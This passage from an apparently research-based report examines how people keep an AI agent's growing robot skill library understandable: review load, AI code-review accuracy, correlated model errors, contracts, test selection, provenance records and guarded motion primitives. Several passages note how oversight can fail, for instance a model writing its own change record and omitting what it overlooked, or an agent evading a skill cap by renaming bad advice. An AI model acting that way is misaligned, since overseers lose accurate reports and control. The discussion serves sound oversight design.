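LYRA also depends on its users knowing the library. When the search for relevant skills misses one, the user types a hint that names it. Meng and colleagues credit part of the system's success to people's overall awareness of which skills a task needs, which they say current model judges lack. Relying on that awareness may be reasonable with 49 skills and users who had taught many of them. The experiments did not test whether users could still give good hints with 500 skills, or with a library that somebody else had taught.

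### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

The best evidence on how human review changes as machine-written code increases comes from software written at companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code.

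By April 2026, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
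| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. People apparently had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra changes received quick approvals, automated reviews or both.

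This didn't cause any obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that merged went from 91% to 85%, which he and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found that they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and none of these measures would detect code that works but that nobody understands.

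The company had unlimited AI tools and many new code repositories, and developers chose when to start using AI, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Reports from other projects are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed a steady share, about 80%, of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor.

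None of these projects is a skill library, and a robot may add functions much more slowly than a company adds code. Wang's library gained only about one accepted change every two rounds, so one person could read them all. Reviewers would have more to read if many robots contributed to one library, or if the agent became better at passing its own tests.

### What reviewers find and miss

Reviewers can miss what is wrong with a change even when they have time to read it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code merged, and somebody reported the other half afterwards.

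The even split comes from how Yang and colleagues sampled the bugs, so it doesn't show that people catch half of all bugs. The sample does allow a comparison by type of bug, and people did better than AI reviewers on problems that make code hard to maintain and worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. Part of this difference may come from how bugs entered the benchmark. A bug that reviewers missed was included only if somebody later reported it, and people are more likely to report a crash than untidy code.

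Yang and colleagues also draw on older research into human review, which found that reviewers make fewer useful comments on large changes. Most of the issues they raise concern maintainability rather than whether the code works. They also find it much harder to spot a defect when they have to reason about code outside the part they are reading.

That last difficulty is the most serious for incremental review. A skill is usually short enough for a reviewer to read all of it carefully, but the fault in the repaired `open_drawer` shows up only in `put_in_drawer`, which the reviewer has no particular reason to open.

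### Letting models do the reviewing

Since people can't keep up, a natural alternative is to have models review the code. Models are already fairly good at finding bugs and have improved quickly. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the model was given a proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, but wasn't told that there was a bug. A review counted as a success if the known bug was among its five most serious comments. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%. Each Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

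Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. The calculation adds the model's finds to what people found without it, so it assumes that people would read just as carefully if they knew a model was also checking. The experience of He and colleagues' company gives some reason to doubt that.

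Models also struggle with some of the cases that matter most in a skill library. Yang and colleagues estimated that, with other features of the change held equal, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines, which would raise a 50% chance to about 72%. The odds were about half as high when the change was itself a bug fix, which would lower a 50% chance to 34%. The researchers suggest that the models concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks. The repair to `open_drawer` is a bug fix whose damage lies outside the changed lines.

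The models' success rates dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. In some failures, the models had relied on a misleading description or code comment. In a skill library, a model usually writes the descriptions as well.

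The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. At this rate, reviewing 200 changes would cost about $600 and produce around 1,250 comments, and reviewing all 19,900 pairs in a library of 200 functions would cost about $59,000 and produce around 125,000. Short functions should cost less to review, since half the changes in the benchmark were longer than 189 lines. People would still have to decide which comments to believe.

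Model reviews don't necessarily save people time, either. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received model-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and worked no faster. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone, but also invented some. People and models working together invented fewer bugs than models alone. Many developers use models as aids. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used AI to understand a pull request, while only 13% to 23% had let it post review comments on its own.

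### Mistakes that author and reviewer share

A model that reviews its own code can repeat the mistake it made when writing it, and ASPIRE's verifier might do this. The model wrote `open_drawer` for an empty gripper, and a second instance reviewing that code may well miss the case where the gripper is already holding something.

Suppose a reviewer misses 28% of bugs, about the rate for Opus 5. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 8%. Now suppose that some bugs are invisible to every reviewer because they all make the same assumption. Let c be the share of such bugs, and r the chance that a reviewer misses any other bug. After k reviews, the share of bugs still undiscovered is

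c + (1 − c)rᵏ.

If c is 20%, a single reviewer who misses 28% of all bugs must miss about 10% of the other bugs. A second review then leaves 21% undiscovered instead of 8%, and further reviews cannot bring the figure below 20%.

Nobody has measured c for robot skills, but there is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard they did so about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). If a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, the rate expected by chance is 33%. Errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

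Using a reviewer from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. The two studies used different tasks, and neither involved reviewing code. Choosing a different company's model is still a sensible precaution, but two approvals should count for less than they would if the reviewers were independent.

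A second review can find new problems, even when the same model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that when one model reviewed twice, both reviews caught only 52.2% of the problems that either caught. The gain may be small for the price, though. In Yang and colleagues' tests, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% and cost 5.55 times as much, while prompting a single agent to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more.

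Running the code, as in the towel test for `open_drawer`, exposes a shared assumption more easily than rereading the code does. Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps during reviews.

### Can people predict what the library will do?

None of these experiments directly tests whether incremental review keeps a library understandable. TroVE's reviewers judged finished solutions, LYRA's users judged behaviour they had just watched, and He and colleagues counted reviews without measuring what the reviewers understood. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues surveyed evaluations of library learning in 2024 and found that researchers mostly measured accuracy or the complexity of individual functions. They cited only the TroVE experiment on how easily people can check the results.

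A direct test would be to have people predict what a program will do before it runs. Researchers could save copies of one robot library when it held 20, 50, 100 and 200 functions. For each copy, they would show people a starting scene, a new request and the program the model wrote for that request. People would predict whether the robot will complete the task, what else it will move and what the gripper will hold at the end. The researchers would then check these predictions by running the program in a simulator. One group would have reviewed every function as it was added, and another would have seen only the names and descriptions.

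Detecting a fall in correct predictions from 80% to 70% would take about 290 predictions for each library size, or around 20 each from 15 people, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the first group's predictions stayed accurate as the library grew, reviewing functions one at a time would have kept the library understandable. If those people could still explain each function but no longer predict what the programs would do, the reviews would have kept only the individual functions understandable. In a harder version, people would see the request without the program, as the robot's owner usually does.

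## Methods for keeping a library understandable as it grows

No published study has run a prediction test of this kind on a robot's skill library, but researchers have built many tools for managing one. Some reduce how much code a reviewer has to read, some select the tests to rerun after a change, and others limit what any function can do, whether or not anyone has read it. SkillOps, Skill-V, RoboBridge, SkillPyramid and SELM, the main systems covered here, all tested whether agents completed more tasks but not whether people understood the resulting libraries, so claims about how these methods affect reviewers are largely inference.

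### Contracts that software can check

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes software that maintains a skill library between tasks. The software gives every skill a contract with five parts. The contract for `open_drawer` might read as follows.

| Part | Meaning | For `open_drawer` |
|---|---|---|
| P | Precondition | The gripper is closed and empty, and the drawer is shut and within reach |
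| O | Operation | The five lines of code |
| A | What the skill produces, with a type | An open drawer |
| V | A check on the result | The drawer is out by 25 centimetres |
| F | Known ways of failing | The fingertips miss the gap behind the handle |

This contract adds a check and a record of failures to the precondition and postcondition, but it leaves out the list of things the function may change. A reviewer who compared the old and new `open_drawer` by these five parts would see that the repaired function works from more starting states and produces the same open drawer, but would not see if it dropped a cup on the way.

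SkillOps joins the skills in a graph with four kinds of link. A dependency link means that one skill's output satisfies part of another's precondition, and a compatibility link means that their types match. A third kind connects skills that duplicate each other, and a fourth connects skills that reach the same goal in different ways. When SkillOps plans a task, one skill may follow another only if both a dependency link and a compatibility link connect them. If there is a dependency link but the types don't match, SkillOps inserts an adapter, a small piece of conversion code. A careful reviewer would then have to read the adapter too.

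`pick` leaves an item in the gripper, so no dependency link would lead from it to `open_drawer`, and the planner would not run them in that order. But `put_in_drawer` makes both calls inside its body, and SkillOps treats that body as a single operation. To catch the fault in a library of functions, software would have to apply the same test to the calls inside each function.

Between tasks, SkillOps scores each skill on how often it helps (U), how much it duplicates others (R), how well its links match (C), its failure rate (F) and whether it lacks a check (G). With equal weights, a skill's health is the average of U, 1 − R, C, 1 − F and 1 − G, and the library's health is the average over all skills. The library average is a poor way to detect a failing skill, because in a library of 200, even a skill whose health drops to zero lowers the average by at most half a percentage point.

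SkillOps then merges duplicates, repairs damaged skills, retires little-used copies and adds missing checks and adapters. Merging only looks for skills with identical text, and repairing only copies missing files from a skill with the same text. Because these steps are simple, a pass over 2,000 skills takes less than a second and costs a fraction of a cent. SkillOps would not detect that `put_in_box` and a differently written function do the same job, or correct the height in either.

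With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps produced plans for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, and 79.5% of them matched an annotated plan at every step. The best of the other methods, in which GPT-4o-mini ranks the skills and plans from the ranking, reached 70.6%. No agent carried out the plans, and the skills were documents that people had written for a different set of tasks, SkillsBench.

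The size of the lead is also doubtful. In a separate comparison, Song and colleagues gave SkillOps and the planner the details of each task in structured form, and both scored 79.5%. Without those details, SkillOps scored 77.3% and the planner 70.8%. The planner scored 70.6% in the main comparison, close to its score without the details, although Song and colleagues say that every method received them.

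Maintenance by itself improved results much less. Song and colleagues tested seven other agents with the same library before and after cleaning. The largest gain was 2.9 points, about 16 more correct plans out of 555, for an agent that searches by keywords and similarity. The planner gained 0.5 points, about three plans. ReAct, an agent that reads the whole library as a list, gained nothing.

One further component could help a reviewer decide what to read first. It passes risk along the dependency links:

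R(s) = (1 − α) r(s) + α max R(s′),

where r(s) is the skill's own risk, the maximum is over the skills that s depends on, and α is between 0 and 1. Applied to calls between functions with α = 0.5, a newly edited `open_drawer` with a risk of 0.8 would raise `put_in_drawer` from 0.1 to 0.45 and `tidy_cutlery` from 0.1 to about 0.28. In the ALFWorld test, removing this component changed the score by only half a point, because the planner did not use the checks it added. Its value for ordering human review is untested.

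### Contracts that change when they turn out wrong

If nobody revises a contract, it will stop matching what the skill does. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each contract as a prediction that later runs can contradict. Its skills are written advice for an agent. Each has an intent that later edits must not change, a procedure, a rubric and version numbers. The rubric lists signs that software can look for in the record of a run, such as a required step or a forbidden action.

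After a run, the software compares the rubric's verdict with the real outcome. A rubric that passes a failed run may be too lenient, and one that fails a successful run may be too strict. A model then proposes a revision. In one case, the rubric for collecting several objects had passed a run that collected one object when the task needed two, so the revision added a counter for distinct objects. In another, the rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. Some successful runs also repeated an action, so the revision raised the limit to three.

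Skill-V tests a revised rubric by applying it and the old one to the same stored runs. It accepts the revision only if the new rubric makes no more errors overall, rejects no larger a share of successful runs, and has balanced accuracy at least as high. Because this check only compares the two rubrics, an accepted revision can still be bad. For example, the revised rubric for repeated actions still rejected two-thirds of the successful runs.

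Without this gate, 9 of 46 revisions made at least one of the three measures worse. With it, none of ten did, which was guaranteed because the gate blocks any such revision. Success on ALFWorld was 95.3% with the gate and 75.0% without it, but Ma and colleagues were also training the agent's own model, so the library does not account for the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the trained model fixed and changed only the library. Success was 78.6% without skills, 89.0% with the initial library and 95.3% with the final one, which had gained new skills as well as revised contracts.

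This method is attractive for robots because replaying stored runs takes no robot time. But the replay only tests whether the rubric sorts old runs correctly, and does not run the revised procedure. The rubrics also match patterns in text, and Ma and colleagues say that visual or continuous settings would need new ways of checking. Skill-V never deletes skills. It restricts bad ones more and more tightly, so a reviewer still has to read them.

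### Keeping the old version until a new one wins

Reviewers don't have to read changes that tests have already rejected, which were nearly all of the changes in Wang's fridge study. *RoboBridge* filters changes strictly. A candidate may add, replace or remove steps in a skill, but it becomes the new version only if it is valid and does better than the current one under comparable conditions.

The rule is reliable only if each version gets enough runs. If both versions have a true success rate of 80% and each gets ten runs, the candidate will score higher about 39% of the time. A candidate with a true success rate of 70% will score higher about one time in five. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% takes about 200 runs of each version. At three minutes a run, those 400 runs would take 20 hours on one robot.

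*RoboRSI* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive procedure for robot code. Each skill has its own test, which specifies a simulated task, the seeds and any set-up needed. The system tries each revision in a separate copy of the library so that a bad edit cannot affect the working copy. If the revision changes a basic skill, the system runs that skill's test and then the complete task. It releases a revision only if the revision succeeds on at least two seeds and a component called the Manager approves it. A revision that fails cannot be resubmitted unchanged. Two successes are weak evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above about 78% at 95% confidence.

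On the physical robot, *RoboRSI* replays the four most recent suitable runs from their recordings instead of moving the arm. A replay can show how new code would interpret an old camera image, but not whether that code would drop a cup that the gripper held throughout the recorded run.

Comparing two versions on the skill's own task can also miss problems that more runs would not reveal. If the tests for `open_drawer` started with a cup in the gripper and the judge checked only the drawer, the repaired version would easily beat the old one, but the comparison would not show what happened to the cup.

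*The Regression Tax* (2026) recommends reporting gains and regressions separately, because a net total can hide regressions. An update that gains five tasks and breaks none has the same net result as one that gains 25 and breaks 20. The second update is far more work for a reviewer, because somebody has to find out why 20 tasks that used to succeed now fail.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

The obvious safeguard after an edit is to run every test again, as LRLL does for the tasks of its current cycle. *Regression test selection* is the practice of running only the tests that the edit could affect. One way to choose them uses a *call graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each function to the functions it calls. Software starts at the edited function and follows the arrows backwards:

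```python
def affected_by(changed, callers):
    """List the changed function and everything that relies on it."""
    found = {changed}
    to_check = [changed]
    while to_check:
        for caller in callers[to_check.pop()]:
            if caller not in found:
                found.add(caller)
                to_check.append(caller)
    return found
```

Here `callers` gives the direct callers of each function. For the repair to `open_drawer`, the search returns the function itself and the five callers that a careful reviewer would recheck, so the tests for `pick`, `put_in_box` and `clear_table` do not need to run.

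Programmers have long used tools to find what a change to code could affect. *TDAD* (2026) cites one called Chianti, which compares call graphs to find the Java methods a change could affect. TDAD adapts the approach for AI coding agents by giving them a text file that lists the tests at risk from each change, so they can run those tests and repair any damage before committing the code. Robotics has been slower to adopt such tools. According to *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026), earlier work on skill libraries had not formalised what happens to existing combinations of skills when one of the skills changes.

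Physical tests are the main obstacle. Li and colleagues point out that software tests usually come with the code and take almost no resources to repeat. For a physical test, someone has to build the judge, and every run takes robot time. Suppose each test takes an hour, with 20 runs of three minutes each, including resetting the scene. Retesting after the two-line repair to `open_drawer` would then take six hours of robot time, compared with nine hours to retest the whole library. Even 20 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above 14%. Simulated runs need no robot time, but a skill that passes in a simulator may still fail on the robot.

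A call graph doesn't show effects that pass through the gripper, so after an edit to `wipe_spill`, the software would not select a test that runs it together with `clear_table`. Engineers could link any two functions that use the gripper, but in this kitchen that would connect nearly every function, and the software would select nearly every test.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* suggests testing new skills in ordered pairs and, if a pair fails, running its two skills in separate steps. It also suggests that when a skill changes, the skills trained alongside it should be retested. Adding one function to a library of 200 creates 400 ordered pairs to test. Testing only the pairs that appear together in the robot's logs would cut that number sharply, but it would miss combinations that the model has not yet tried.

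Some of these checks need no robot. *Towards Agentic Robots* mentions VASO, which evaluates edits to skills with a *model checker*. This program searches a simplified description of a system for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. A description of the kitchen could be as small as "the gripper is empty or full" and "the drawer is open or shut". If the rule is that items may leave the gripper only at their destination, `pick` followed by the repaired `open_drawer` breaks it. The search takes a fraction of a second, but someone has to write the rule and keep the description of the kitchen accurate.

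### Fewer functions, with more callers

The most direct way to reduce reading is to keep less code. *SKILLPYRAMID* (Xiong, Miao and colleagues, 2026) arranges written skills in layers. When several skills contain the same steps, a model moves those steps into a smaller skill in a lower layer and rewrites the originals to refer to it. The model also writes more general skills in a higher layer that describe how to combine those below.

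The kitchen library has an obvious candidate. The first five lines of `put_in_box` are the whole of `pick`, so the function could shrink to this:

```python
def put_in_box(item):
    """Pick up the named item and drop it in the box."""
    pick(item)
    bx, by, bz = locate("box")
    move_arm(bx, by, bz + 0.20)
    open_gripper()
```

A reviewer now has four fewer lines to read, and improving the grasping method takes one edit instead of two. But a mistake in `pick` would now affect the seven functions that call it directly or indirectly, up from five. Those seven are every other function in the table except `open_drawer`.

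Consolidation therefore gives reviewers less to read when functions are new but more to check when they change. This is worthwhile if `pick` has a clear contract and rarely changes, but not if the agent keeps adjusting it to suit its latest task. Parameters add still more to check. With 30 items and five containers, `put_in` covers 150 combinations, not counting different heights, and its two original examples tested only two of them.

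*ReSkill* can instead copy a tested skill into another task's program, with or without changes. An edit to one copy cannot break the other task, but a fault in the original is present in every copy, and someone has to find all the copies to fix it.

In text-based simulations of housework, shopping and school science, agents using SkillPyramid's layered hierarchy earned higher rewards than agents that had the same initial skills in a flat list. The average across four models was 73.7, compared with 65.8 for the flat list, and the hierarchy did better in 19 of 20 comparisons. The layers themselves may explain little of this improvement. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a hierarchy frozen after it was built gave rewards of 76.4 for housework and 73.7 for science, compared with 75.7 and 71.6 for the flat list. Adding new skills to the hierarchy during use raised the rewards to 81.4 and 76.3.

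Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a successful run does not prove a skill correct. Their system has no firm way to roll back a skill that later turns out to be wrong, so an error can spread to the skills that reuse it.

A library can also stay small by deleting skills. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, allow at most 30 active skills, which are short texts. Each skill has a confidence score, which goes up or down by one when a model votes on it, and a utility score u, which follows the results of the tasks that used it:

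u ← 0.6u + 0.4r,

where r is the average reward on the latest of those tasks. SELM retires a skill when its utility falls below a threshold or its confidence falls below zero. The retired name goes into a "graveyard", and no new skill may use it. The agent could still write the same bad advice under another name.

On spreadsheet tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the full system scored 56.5%. It scored 50.4% without the graveyard and 42.5% without the test that a new version of the library must pass. The model scored 44.3% with no skills, so untested updates seem to have made the library useless or slightly harmful.

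At ten minutes a skill, a person could read 30 skills in five hours, and a fixed limit on the number of skills keeps that time from growing. But a limit on the number of functions may encourage the agent to write longer ones, and Wang's 3,000-line shelf finder would count as a single skill. A limit on total lines would be harder to evade. Deleting functions also takes more care than deleting advice, because any code that calls a deleted function stops working. Like Ratchet's rule, the utility score penalises a skill that helps a little with very hard tasks.

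### Records of what changed and why

When a function misbehaves, a reviewer wants to know when it last changed and what evidence supported the change. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on changing skill libraries and divides a skill's life into eight stages, from gathering evidence to governance. The survey's two main tools for governance are provenance, such as SafeEvolve's lineage records, and *rollback*, which restores an earlier version.

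Li also names ten operations that can change a library. If the agent labelled each change with its operation, a reviewer would know roughly where to look. For a library of functions, the reviewer might check the following:

| Operation | What the reviewer would need to check |
|---|---|
| Add or compose | The new function and the contracts it relies on |
| Refine or rewrite | The edited function, and its callers if the contract changed |
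| Merge | The callers of both old functions |
| Split | The callers, and the order in which the parts must run |
| Prune | That no remaining function calls the deleted one |
| Abstract | Which parameter values are safe |
| Rerank | Which functions the model will now see, although no code has changed |
| Distil | The behaviour itself, if the skill has moved into a model's weights |

A useful record can be short. This one describes the repair to the drawer function:

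```yaml
skill: open_drawer
version: 2
reason: cup in gripper hit the drawer handle
change: open and close the gripper before reaching for the handle
tested_from: gripper empty, drawer shut
judge_checked: drawer open by 25 cm
callers_retested: none
```

The record shows that the agent fixed a problem that occurred when the gripper was full, then tested the fix with the gripper empty, and that no caller was retested. A reviewer could see both gaps in a few seconds without reading any other function, even though the two added lines of code look harmless. This depends on software filling in the record's fields, because a model that wrote its own record could leave out whatever it had overlooked.

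Rollback is quick but not always safe. Suppose the model wrote `fetch` after the repair and allowed it to start with the gripper open, which is how `put_in_box` leaves it. Restoring the old `open_drawer` would save the towel but could break `fetch`, because the open fingers might not fit behind the handle. A rollback therefore needs the same tests as any other change.

### Limits that apply to every function

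All the methods so far require someone, or some program, to know something about the skills. A limit built into the primitives does not. Every function in the kitchen library moves the robot through `move_arm`, `open_gripper` and `close_gripper`, so a rule in those three primitives covers every skill, including the ones that nobody has read and the programs that the model writes for a single request. For example:

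```python
def guarded_open_gripper():
    """Open the gripper unless an item would fall more than 5 cm."""
    if holding_something() and height_below_item() > 0.05:
        raise RuntimeError("Refusing to drop the held item")
    open_gripper()
```

If skills can call only this guarded version, the repaired `open_drawer` stops before it drops the cup. People have to review the rule only once, however many functions the library gains. Speed limits and boundaries around the work area work the same way. The rules must be kept outside the library, where the agent cannot edit them. SkillReact's check at installation also doesn't depend on reading the code, but it restricts which skills an agent may have together, while these limits apply to each movement.

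The guard has drawbacks. It would block `put_in_box`, which has always dropped things from 20 centimetres, and somebody would have to rewrite that function to lower the item first. It also depends on sensors, which could miss a thin towel. Stopping can be the wrong response, for instance when the robot is holding a hot pan over someone's arm. A limit rules out some bad outcomes but doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do instead.

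Checking more often is another way to limit damage. *RoboBridge* lets the agent perform at most one physical operation before it receives new observations and decides again. *RoboRSI* counts a basic task as complete only if observations taken after the last action confirm the result. A robot that looked again after each movement might notice that the cup was gone before reaching over the drawer. But `put_in_box` makes six movements, so clearing ten items from a table would take 60 model decisions instead of one function call, which would remove much of the benefit of storing a function.

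### What would have caught the drawer faults

In the drawer example, `put_in_drawer` hit the handle when it carried a cup, and the repair to `open_drawer` then made it drop whatever it was carrying.

| Method | Cup hits the handle | Repaired function drops the item |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that covers the gripper and lists side effects | Yes, if someone or some program checks each call | Yes, when the reviewer compares the two versions |
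| SkillOps's five-part contract | Yes, if software checks calls inside functions | Not reliably, because it does not list side effects |
| Skill-V's revisions | Only after the cup has failed | Only after an item has fallen |
| Old and new versions compared on the drawer task alone | No | No, and the repair might win |
| Tests selected with a call graph | No, because `open_drawer` had not changed | Yes, through the towel test for `put_in_drawer` |
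| Test of `pick` followed by `open_drawer` | Yes, if the test uses a cup | Yes, if the judge checks the gripper |
| Merging, layering or deleting skills | No | No |
| Provenance record | Perhaps, by showing that only a towel was used | Perhaps, by showing that no caller was retested |
| Limit on opening the gripper | No | Yes for the cup, perhaps not for the towel |

The second fault would have been easy to catch. Selecting tests with the call graph would have included the existing towel test, and the towel would have landed on the table in the first run. The first fault is harder to catch because no test in the library used a wide object. Someone had to think of the cup, either when writing the precondition for `open_drawer` or when choosing what the gripper would hold in a test.
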